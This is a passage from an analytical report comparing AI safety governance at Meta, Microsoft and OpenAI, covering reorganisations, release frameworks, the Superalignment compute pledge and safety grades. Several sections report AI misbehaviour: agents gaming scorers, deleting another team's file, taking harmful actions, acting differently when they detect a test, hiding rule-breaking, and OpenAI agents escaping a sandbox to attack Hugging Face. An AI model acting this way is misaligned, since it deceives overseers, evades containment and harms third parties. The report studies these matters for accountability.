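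Shared release approval is therefore probably a stronger check when the partners want different things and test separately. It adds much less when both are in a hurry, as they were in early 2023, when OpenAI wanted people to use its models and Microsoft wanted to challenge Google in search.

Microsoft's interests have since moved further from OpenAI's. Nadella told investors in July 2026 that customers should be able to switch between models and not be "subject to the refusals of one model". A company with several suppliers loses less by holding back one supplier's model, so Microsoft can now be a stricter partner than it was in 2023. But easy switching weakens each developer's safeguards, because a request that one model refuses may succeed with another.

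## Meta: a frontier lab inside an advertising company

Meta builds its own frontier models, and no outside partner has a say over their release. It has no cloud business on the scale of Google's or Microsoft's. Advertising pays for the lab, and *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) put advertising income at more than $40 billion a quarter. The main contest has been between people who want better models and people who want to use them in Facebook and Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has changed which group is in charge several times.

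### From a research lab to a product group and back

Meta, then called Facebook, founded its research lab, FAIR, in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. FAIR's researchers published most of their work and built the first Llama model, which came out in February 2023. That same month Zuckerberg created a separate group to put generative AI into products. FAIR kept its freedom, but the new group took over Llama, the company's most important AI project.

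The product group's Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025. Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a popular chatbot ranking, where it came second, and then released a different version to the public. LeCun, who later left to found a start-up, told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the group. LeCun isn't a neutral witness, because he had disagreements with Meta over research, but Zuckerberg's next steps fit LeCun's account.

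In June 2025 Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs, which combined FAIR, the AI product teams, the teams that built Meta's models and a new lab for the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang came from the data-labelling company Scale AI, as part of a $14.3 billion deal, to run the new organisation as chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, took charge of AI products and applied research. Goldman noted that Wang was not a computer scientist, which might not please the scientists who would work under him.

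In August Wang divided the organisation into four units: TBD Lab, which trains the largest models; FAIR; products and applied research; and infrastructure. Two months later Meta cut about 600 jobs, all outside TBD Lab. As at Google, the next big model took priority over long-term research, although at Meta no cloud customers were involved.

### Wang's dispute with Cox and Bosworth

Wang's lab soon came into conflict with the managers of Meta's older businesses. Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025) summarised a New York Times report on meetings that autumn. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wanted Wang's team to train its new model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with rival models before turning to products.

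Both sides had a reasonable case. If a better model raised advertising revenue by only 1%, Meta would gain more than $400 million a quarter, and no competitor has the same data. But a lab that spent its first year tuning feeds might have produced another model that nobody outside Meta wanted to use.

The newspaper also reported that Bosworth had been told to cut $2 billion from the proposed 2026 budget of Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses, to fund Wang's team. Meta disputes this. If the report is right, Meta's leadership moved money from one long-term bet to another it now preferred.

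Wang seems to have got most of what he wanted. His lab's first model, the general-purpose Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said the team had spent the previous nine months rebuilding its AI systems from scratch, so this work was already under way during the dispute. *Life After Llama* reported that Muse Spark scored 52 on a composite index of AI abilities, against 57 for the best models from Google and OpenAI at the time. It isn't clear whether the lab also used the data that Cox and Bosworth had in mind.

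The dispute was not about safety, and it is hard to say which plan would have been safer. Wang's plan meant building more capable models sooner, which brings forward dangers such as help with weapons. The plan that Cox and Bosworth favoured would have put more AI into feeds that billions of people use, with more risk to their privacy and wellbeing.

### Meta's structure at the end of 2026

Meta kept reorganising in 2026. It drafted engineers into the Applied AI unit, which led to the revolt in June. In August it reportedly dropped a plan to restructure around AI, which would have eliminated thousands of jobs, because the AI wasn't good enough (Shanklin, 2026, *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*). Meta had spent a year telling managers to write code. By September it was asking some engineers in an important AI division if they wanted to lead teams again (Tronco, 2026,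 *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*).

On September 28 Meta (2026) announced Meta Enterprise Platform, a new unit led by CJ Desai that will help businesses use AI. The unit could give Meta some of the conflicts over chips that Google and Microsoft have. Santosh Janardhan, the head of infrastructure and the executive who knows most about Meta's chips, said in November that he would leave in early 2027, according to 财经网's *Meta基础设施主管与工程联席主管将离职* (2026). Wang was still chief AI officer in late November.

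### Companion chatbots and teenagers

The best-documented safety decision at Meta dates from early 2024, when the product group still ran generative AI and was building companion chatbots, which play characters that users can befriend or flirt with. Internal emails and messages about the chatbots became public in January 2026 through a filing in New Mexico attorney general Raúl Torrez's lawsuit against Meta. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described the filing.

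In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he didn't think it "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors". Other safety staff objected more generally to chatbots built for romantic and sexual companionship.

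The filing contains no messages that Zuckerberg wrote himself. His views come from colleagues' notes:

| Question | What some staff wanted | Zuckerberg's position, as colleagues recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| May adults create underage characters for romance? | No | No |
| May chatbots have explicit conversations with minors? | No | Not with younger teenagers, at least |
| How strict should the overall rules be? | Stricter | "Less restrictive than proposed" |
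| Should parents be able to turn the chatbots off? | Yes | No |

According to the third entry, which comes from a summary of a meeting on February 20, 2024, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to frame its policy around "choice and non-censorship" and to let adults have racier conversations about sex. The fourth comes from an exchange between two employees in March. One wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by "Mark". The exchange also mentioned work on romance chatbots for users under 18.

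Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought Meta's approach was unwise and expected a backlash. He feared that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for".

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the state was "cherry-picking" documents. He said even these showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots shouldn't be available to younger users and that adults shouldn't be able to create underage romantic characters. That is a fair reading of the first two rows, but it doesn't address the evidence on parental controls. That evidence is second-hand, because an employee was repeating what the product group's leaders had said about Zuckerberg, and they might have exaggerated his view to win the argument. Meta could correct the record by releasing the rest of the discussion.

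### When the chief executive takes a side

New Mexico's filing alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. If this is right, the dispute was simpler than a contest between divisions, because the product group didn't have to win over a chief executive who wanted much the same thing. Product leaders may have shaped his view beforehand, which would be influence activity, but the published messages don't show it.

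More chips or a larger budget wouldn't have helped the safety staff give parents an off switch once Zuckerberg had rejected one. The staff also couldn't easily appeal to anyone above him, because he controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes.

Even Zuckerberg's reported instructions didn't fully take effect. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters and would engage in sexual role-play with users of any age. In August Reuters revealed official guidelines that allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta told Reuters that approving this had been an error and that it was changing its policies, but told Engadget that the passages were hypothetical examples and not actual policy. Either the product group didn't follow Zuckerberg's instructions or its safeguards failed. A chief executive who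 wants looser rules overall may find it hard to make staff enforce the few strict ones.

Meta changed course after these reports. In October 2025 it announced parental controls for its AI characters, and in January 2026 it removed teenagers' access until a new version was ready, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. The pause came two years after Sinha's warning and days before the filing became public. This fits the prediction that large companies act on visible harms after a scandal. It also shows the limits of relying on scandal for protection, because Clegg had warned of this one and Meta went ahead anyway.

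### The New Mexico judgments

New Mexico won its case, but mostly on grounds other than Meta's chatbots, so the verdict does not establish who decided what about them. The state had sued in December 2023, before Meta released the companions, and its main complaint was that adults could use Facebook and Instagram to exploit children. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and ordered Meta to pay $375 million (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico*). That is $5,000 for each violation, the legal maximum.

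In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered changes for users under 18 in New Mexico, including restrictions on AI chatbots. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that he left features such as infinite scroll alone because other companies also use them, and restricting them only at Meta would harm the company. Meta said it would appeal and that it was confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

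The two penalties total $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. Investors "seemed to shrug off" the judgments, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta may care more about the order to change its products, since other states are also suing.

In October, in another New Mexico case, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay a far larger sum, $25 billion, for misleading Facebook users about matters including privacy, misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). That is about five months' profit. A penalty of this size could make executives at headquarters listen to the company's safety and legal staff, though it punishes misleading statements rather than harm caused by a product.

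### Who approves a frontier model at Meta

Meta handles catastrophic risks under separate rules. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it updated in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. The framework counts a harm only if it is sudden or irreversible and could not happen on the same scale without general-purpose AI. Damage that builds up over months of conversations with a teenager would fall outside the framework, and Meta's ordinary product reviews would cover it.

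Meta first tests a model without its safeguards and assigns it to one of three levels:

| Level | Meaning | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model couldn't substantially help to cause a listed catastrophe | Release it |
| High | Releasing the model could substantially help to cause one | Release it only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Even developing the model further could do so, or its release would make an attack possible that Meta can't otherwise prevent | Continue development only if the risk is "within acceptable levels" |

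An earlier version of the framework, which Meta linked to safety commitments it had signed in May 2024, required Meta to stop developing a critical-risk model. "Acceptable" leaves more room for judgement than "stop", though the difference may be small in practice because Meta could resume development once it had reduced the risk. Meta also promises to protect a critical-risk model from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a condition it does not attach to less dangerous high-risk models.

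Wang, the chief AI officer, and a director of alignment and risk who works under him assign the risk level. One passage of the framework allows either of them to approve a release, while another requires Wang's approval. Lawyers, policy staff and compliance staff take part in the review, another internal team checks the process periodically, and the board has general oversight. The framework gives none of these groups an explicit veto over a frontier model, although Meta requires a separate risk review before any product launch.

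The lab therefore makes its own release decisions, as at Google, but Meta assigns them to a named executive instead of a forum, so outsiders at least know whom to hold responsible. However, Wang's main task is to catch up with rivals, and he also decides whether the model that would do so is safe enough to release. Meta is still developing a procedure for staff to report breaches of the framework anonymously, but those reports will also go to Wang.

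Unusually, Meta requires Wang to ensure that the director has enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" risk assessment. The requirement sets no amount, so it is weaker than a ring-fenced budget, and Wang needs the same chips for training. Still, the director can cite this written commitment when training and risk assessment compete for chips.

### How Meta has used the framework

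Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* shows how the company applied the framework. Before adding safeguards, Meta couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so it put Muse Spark at the high risk level. It then added refusals and monitoring. With these safeguards, Muse Spark refused 98% of dangerous requests on one biology test, compared with 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wang and the director judged the remaining risk moderate or lower, and Meta released the model.

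These safeguards depend on Meta keeping control of the model. Anyone could download the Llama models and retrain them to stop refusing requests, but Muse Spark is closed, as *Life After Llama* explains. Meta's tests assumed that users couldn't obtain the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An open release would have needed a different safety argument, so closing the model made it easier to approve, whatever Meta's main reason for doing so.

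The report also includes results unfavorable to Meta. In a test of whether a model working as an agent would take harmful actions to reach a goal, Muse Spark did so in 48% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta considered this less urgent because Muse Spark couldn't yet use people's connected accounts and tools. In July, Meta opened the next version, which could use such tools, to outside developers. By then the figure had fallen to 1%, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Instructions hidden in web pages or files also fooled the new version far less often. Meta limited a weak model's powers and extended them once the model improved, as a careful developer should.

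Muse Spark often recognised that it was being tested, at the highest rate Apollo Research had seen in any model. In Meta's own checks, the model suspected a test in about 20% of samples from public tests but only 2% from internal ones. Meta found that this suspicion changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them on dangerous abilities. The test of harmful actions by agents is public, so part of the improvement in July could come from a model that had learned to recognise the test.

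Meta's rules also address the kind of gap that Microsoft's test of Bing in India exposed. They require a preliminary safety assessment before Meta tries a more capable model on a small share of users. Meta reported doing this for early versions of Muse Spark, with the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse already switched on. But the full report is dated April 28, almost three weeks after the public launch.

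Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September, has a further safeguard called Sentinel. This separate system decides whether each action the agent proposes may go ahead, needs the user's approval or is forbidden, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's executives acknowledged that people who must approve every small step may start agreeing without reading.

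Meta publishes these reports for models it releases, so they can't show whether Wang has ever refused one. ANI (2026) reported that in November he called for a fundamental rethink of how the industry develops advanced AI, but calling for change is easier than holding back a model. The contrast with the chatbot case may also partly reflect differences in the available evidence. New Mexico obtained employees' private messages about the companions, which showed an argument that Meta had never disclosed. Nobody has published the equivalent messages for Muse Spark, so outsiders can't tell whether its approval was as orderly as Meta's report suggests.

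## OpenAI and a comparison of safety records across companies

If safety work loses out mainly because divisions compete, a company without older businesses should support it better. In 2023 OpenAI had no advertising or cloud business to protect, and it made an unusually specific promise about safety research. Its record on that promise is a useful test of this explanation.

### The Superalignment pledge

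OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023) announced a team that would work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work, and solve the core technical problems within four years.

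In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the following four years. Because the promise covered only compute secured by then, later purchases wouldn't increase it. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team, which it called its "chief basic research bet", and it expected many other teams to contribute.

The company didn't explain how it would spread the compute over the four years. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the researchers never learned which of several schedules it meant. Suppose, with an invented number, that OpenAI had secured 10,000 accelerators:

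| Schedule | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% every year | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,700 |

Giving 20% every year would provide four times as much computing as giving 5% every year. Even 20% of the initial supply would become a small share as the company grew. If OpenAI started with 10,000 accelerators and doubled its supply each year, 20% of the initial supply would be 2,000 accelerators, or 2.5% of the 80,000 it would have in the fourth year.

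### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. The sources said senior managers routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

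According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That is far below what most readers of the announcement would have expected. It doesn't strictly prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years run until July 2027, and the team could have received 1% in the first year if most of the compute was scheduled for the fourth. But a promise offers researchers very little protection if a company can keep it for three years while giving them almost nothing.

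Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, never returned to work. The sources thought he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win it more chips. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized", though he had no access to what happened behind the scenes.

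Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He added, in a passage quoted by OODA Loop, that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". He wanted much more effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models. OpenAI then dissolved his team of about 25 people and moved them to other jobs. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research.

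Altman replied that Leike was right and that "we have a lot more to do", according to TheBlaze. In a longer post, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theoretical work on controlling future models towards testing the models OpenAI was already building. When US senators later asked whether OpenAI would honour its pledge, the company answered that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years. "AI safety" is broader than controlling superintelligent AI and could include routine tests of ChatGPT.

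Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back the shares of former staff who criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Anonymity makes the sources' motives hard to judge, but six people gave much the same account, and Leike supported part of it under his own name.

It is less clear which work got the chips instead. Leike blamed products, but the refusals came through the head of research, so the chips may have gone to training new models, as chips from Google's exploratory projects did in 2024. Either way, long-term safety research without a protected budget did not get the chips, even at a company with no older business. This can therefore happen outside a conglomerate, though a conglomerate's other divisions could make it more likely.

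### Research, applications and safety teams since 2025

OpenAI now looks more like a multidivisional firm. In May 2025 Altman announced that Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, would run a separate applications organisation while he concentrated on research, computing power and safety. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, an unsigned and openly hostile article, states that he later gave up direct responsibility for safety and that OpenAI renamed its product side "AGI Deployment". The split between research and applications came a year after the Superalignment team closed, so it can't explain that team's shortage of chips.

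OpenAI moved its safety teams into its research division. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

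The arrangement keeps safety staff close to the people who build the models. Google also gave this as a reason for moving its responsible-AI teams into DeepMind in 2024. But it makes one manager responsible for both research progress and caution. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests giving these responsibilities to different people if her pay or promotion depends on progress.

A dispute over another safety team followed in August. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agreed that senior staff in existing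 teams now held these responsibilities. Constantin had first concluded that no single team could have an overview, and later admitted that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Since the research leaders all report to Jain, she does have an overview, but it isn't public whether she has the staff and time to use it.

OpenAI has one safeguard that Google lacks, at least on paper. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs a board-level Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release, as Fortune (2025) reported. He said its remit ranged from weapons to chatbots that harm people's mental health. Google's AGI Futures Council only advises. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI for the US government, to OpenAI's committee.

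The committee still depends on others to tell it about problems. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that OpenAI's staff dismissals that October exposed the danger of letting AI companies supervise themselves. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he has a clear position in this debate, but his concern is relevant to any committee that learns about a lab from its employees.

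### How often each company's models cheat

Companies are hard to compare by their broken promises and reorganisations, but easier to compare by a common test of their models. On December 1, 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

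Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of every variant. Gray Swan then averages the share of runs with cheating across the scenarios. These are eight of the 20 models it tested:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
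| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which has an older business, made the seven models that cheated least. This is evidence against the idea that a large parent makes its lab's models safer. But Google's own models vary widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 54.8 percentage points more often than Gemini 4 Neon, a wider gap than the 50.1 points between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both Gemini models have the same parent company, so its structure can't account for most of that difference. Gemini 4 is a newer generation, and Google designs its Flash models to be cheap to run, either of which might matter more than corporate structure.

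The small differences near the top may be partly luck. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has a statistical uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also depends on which danger Gray Swan measures. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI agent in a web page or file.

Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, co-founded Gray Swan and is its chief technical adviser, according to Datadog's *Zico Kolter*. Gray Swan ranks OpenAI's model first and also sells private tests to AI developers. It pays for its public tests itself, has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes its data, but it keeps the test questions secret so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the results. A similar result from an unconnected tester would be more convincing,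 though none of this shows bias.

The leading companies' models look worse in the British government's tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models in a study of hacking tasks broke the rules or used shortcuts. UK AISI, which ran the study, found that the models didn't consistently admit this when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. These results don't contradict Gray Swan's, because the tasks were different and several of the models were older, but they suggest that how often a model cheats depends heavily on the task.

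OpenAI also had the most dramatic failure, in July 2026, when its agents escaped from their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal recounts that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Four months later, OpenAI's newest model had the lowest rate of cheating. The company may have learned from the incident, or the new model may simply behave better on Gray Swan's tasks.

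Customers don't want an agent that fakes its results, so even a lab that cares only about sales would try to reduce cheating. A low cheating score is therefore weak evidence of whether a company pays for safety work that brings in no money, such as the research the Superalignment team wanted to do.

### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. Researchers gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The index does not cover Microsoft.

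| Company | Parent or older business | Score | Overall grade | Current harms | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | None | 2.28 | C | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 2.01 | C | C | C- |
| Meta | Social networks | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | None | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Online retail | 0.87 | D- | C- | D- |
| xAI | SpaceX | 0.65 | F | F | F |
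| DeepSeek | A hedge fund | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | None | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The column for current harms is the closest test of the prediction that large parent companies protect the public better from visible product harms. Google did no better than OpenAI and worse than Anthropic, and Meta did worse than all three. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the column combines safety tests and serious incidents with watermarking, privacy and military use.

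All four leading companies have also weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits, according to the institute. Some of the new promises depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have no older divisions whose managers could have demanded these changes, so competition between companies is a better explanation than competition within them.

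The grades are less precise than they look. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+. The institute also gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute, even if its products are no more dangerous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use.

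The institute's advice to OpenAI is more informative than the grade. The institute urged the company to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks. It also found that Google had not made clear which body could stop a release without top executives' agreement. The two companies therefore have a similar weakness despite their different structures.

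### Why the scores can't isolate a company's structure

The index covers too few companies to settle whether independent labs score higher than labs inside larger businesses, because the result depends on how two of the nine are classified. Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Mistral have no parent company, and their scores average 1.54. Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud belong to larger businesses, and their scores average 1.40. xAI and DeepSeek could be placed in either group, since xAI was independent until SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Counting both as independent lowers the independent labs' average to 1.21, below the 1.40 for labs with parents. Counting both as having parents instead lowers that group's average to 1.06, well below the independent labs' 1.54.

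Comparing only the four leaders provides little evidence that company structure affects safety scores. The two independent labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, scored higher than Google DeepMind and Meta. But four companies can form six pairs, so if structure made no difference, the independent labs would still take the top two places one time in six.

The companies also differ in more than structure. Anthropic's leaders have made safety part of its appeal to staff and customers, while Meta has recently focused mostly on catching up with rivals. People who care most about safety may prefer to found their own company instead of joining a large one, which would make independent labs look safer even if independence had no effect. The research on conglomerates has the same problem, because companies choose whether to diversify. Tests of the models themselves are also noisy because the models differ in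 size and age.

### Comparing a lab with itself

A better method is to follow one lab before and after a reorganisation, which keeps its history and many of its staff the same. Since the whole industry changes quickly, the comparison also needs a similar lab that did not reorganise. The estimated effect of the reorganisation is

(A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

where A₁ and A₂ are the results at the reorganised lab before and after the change, and B₁ and B₂ are the results at the other lab. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers at the first lab used to get each model 20 days before launch and now get it 12 days before, a loss of eight days. If testers at the second lab went from 18 days to 15 over the same period, the reorganisation probably cost the first lab's testers five days. This works only if the two labs would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

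xAI looks like a candidate. Its grade fell from D to F between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East listed it under its new name, SpaceXAI. But DeepSeek's grade also fell from D to F, so on this measure the takeover had no separate effect. The institute had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, which could have lowered xAI's grade without any change in its behaviour.

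Google and OpenAI both reorganized their safety teams between July and September 2026, after the index stopped collecting evidence, so the next edition will be the first that can cover those changes. The institute may be able to make a reasonable comparison between editions, because 35 of the 37 indicators in the summer edition matched those in the previous one. But the institute relies mostly on published material, so it will notice a missing document more easily than a team's loss of computing chips.

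Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models, compared with 20 for cheating, so they may include several releases from before and after each reorganisation. Even in these larger sets, a new model usually differs from the last one in size and training as well as in who supervised its testers. A company's results can also change from one version to the next, as when Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 10 percentage points less often than Claude Opus 5.

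OpenAI had no older business before or after November 2023, but the balance of power among its leaders changed then, and most of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team's access to chips got worse afterwards. This suggests that having a powerful ally mattered more than how the company was divided, though one source said the shortage began earlier, which would weaken that inference. OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets for 2023 and 2024 would show when the shortage began. Similar records from Google, Microsoft and Meta would allow a proper comparison, especially alongside the dates on which testers received each model, but the companies keep them private.

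## Ways to protect safety work from commercial pressure

A powerful ally like Ilya Sutskever can protect a safety team only until he leaves, so safety work also needs safeguards that don't depend on one person. Five common ones are a budget reserved for safety, a reporting line to the board, a pre-release review with the power to block a launch, oversight by outsiders, and protection for staff who object. Banks, aircraft makers and NASA have tried versions of these for longer than AI companies have, and investigators have documented some of the cases where they failed.

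### A ring-fenced budget

Reserving chips, money or staff for safety work discourages lobbying over them and lets the safety team plan work that takes longer than a quarter.

After the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven were lost in February 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended this kind of protection. It said that NASA's culture had to change. It also called for a new engineering authority that NASA headquarters would fund directly, and independent funding for the agency's safety office, as Spaceflight Now reported. The shuttle programme had lost 40% of its budget and workforce in the 1990s, according to Warwick.

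The main cost of reserving computing power for safety work is the income it would have earned. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators, reserves 2% of them for safety and could rent each one out for $3 an hour. The 2,000 reserved accelerators would have earned about $53 million a year. If the safety team uses them only 70% of the time, idle time accounts for about $16 million of that. The company can lend idle accelerators to other units, but the safety team must be able to take them back at once, or the borrowers will start to rely on them.

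A budget reserved for safety research fails if executives can define it loosely, as OpenAI did when it pledged a fifth of its existing chips without a yearly schedule. A stronger promise would reserve a fixed share of the company's current computing power each quarter and specify which work counts. Someone outside the research division would also need to check the records, because managers could otherwise relabel routine product tests as safety research.

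### A reporting line to the board

Managers can ignore a danger even if a well-funded safety team finds it. If the head of safety reports to the board of directors, or at least meets it without the chief executive, nobody who wants to launch a model can withhold or soften the team's warnings first. The best statistical evidence on this comes from banks, where traders earn the money and risk managers try to prevent large losses.

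Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. From company filings, they scored each bank's risk management on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive of the bank
- whether the officer was among its five highest-paid people
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
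- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking and finance
- whether that committee met more often than average.

They combined the six measures using principal component analysis, a statistical method that sets the weights based on how the measures vary together, so they didn't have to choose the weights. Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

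Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006, roughly a typical gap between banks, had 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. If the average bank's shares fell by 10% on the worst days, a higher-scoring bank's would have fallen by about 8.9%. The higher-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in those years.

Strong risk managers may not have caused all of this, because a cautious bank might choose both safer loans and stronger risk management. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years and didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change.

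To separate the two explanations, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, which the bank's own caution shouldn't determine. Higher predicted scores were still linked to lower tail risk. However, banks of similar size may have other things in common. Ellul and Yerramilli thought both explanations mattered and were very difficult to tell apart.

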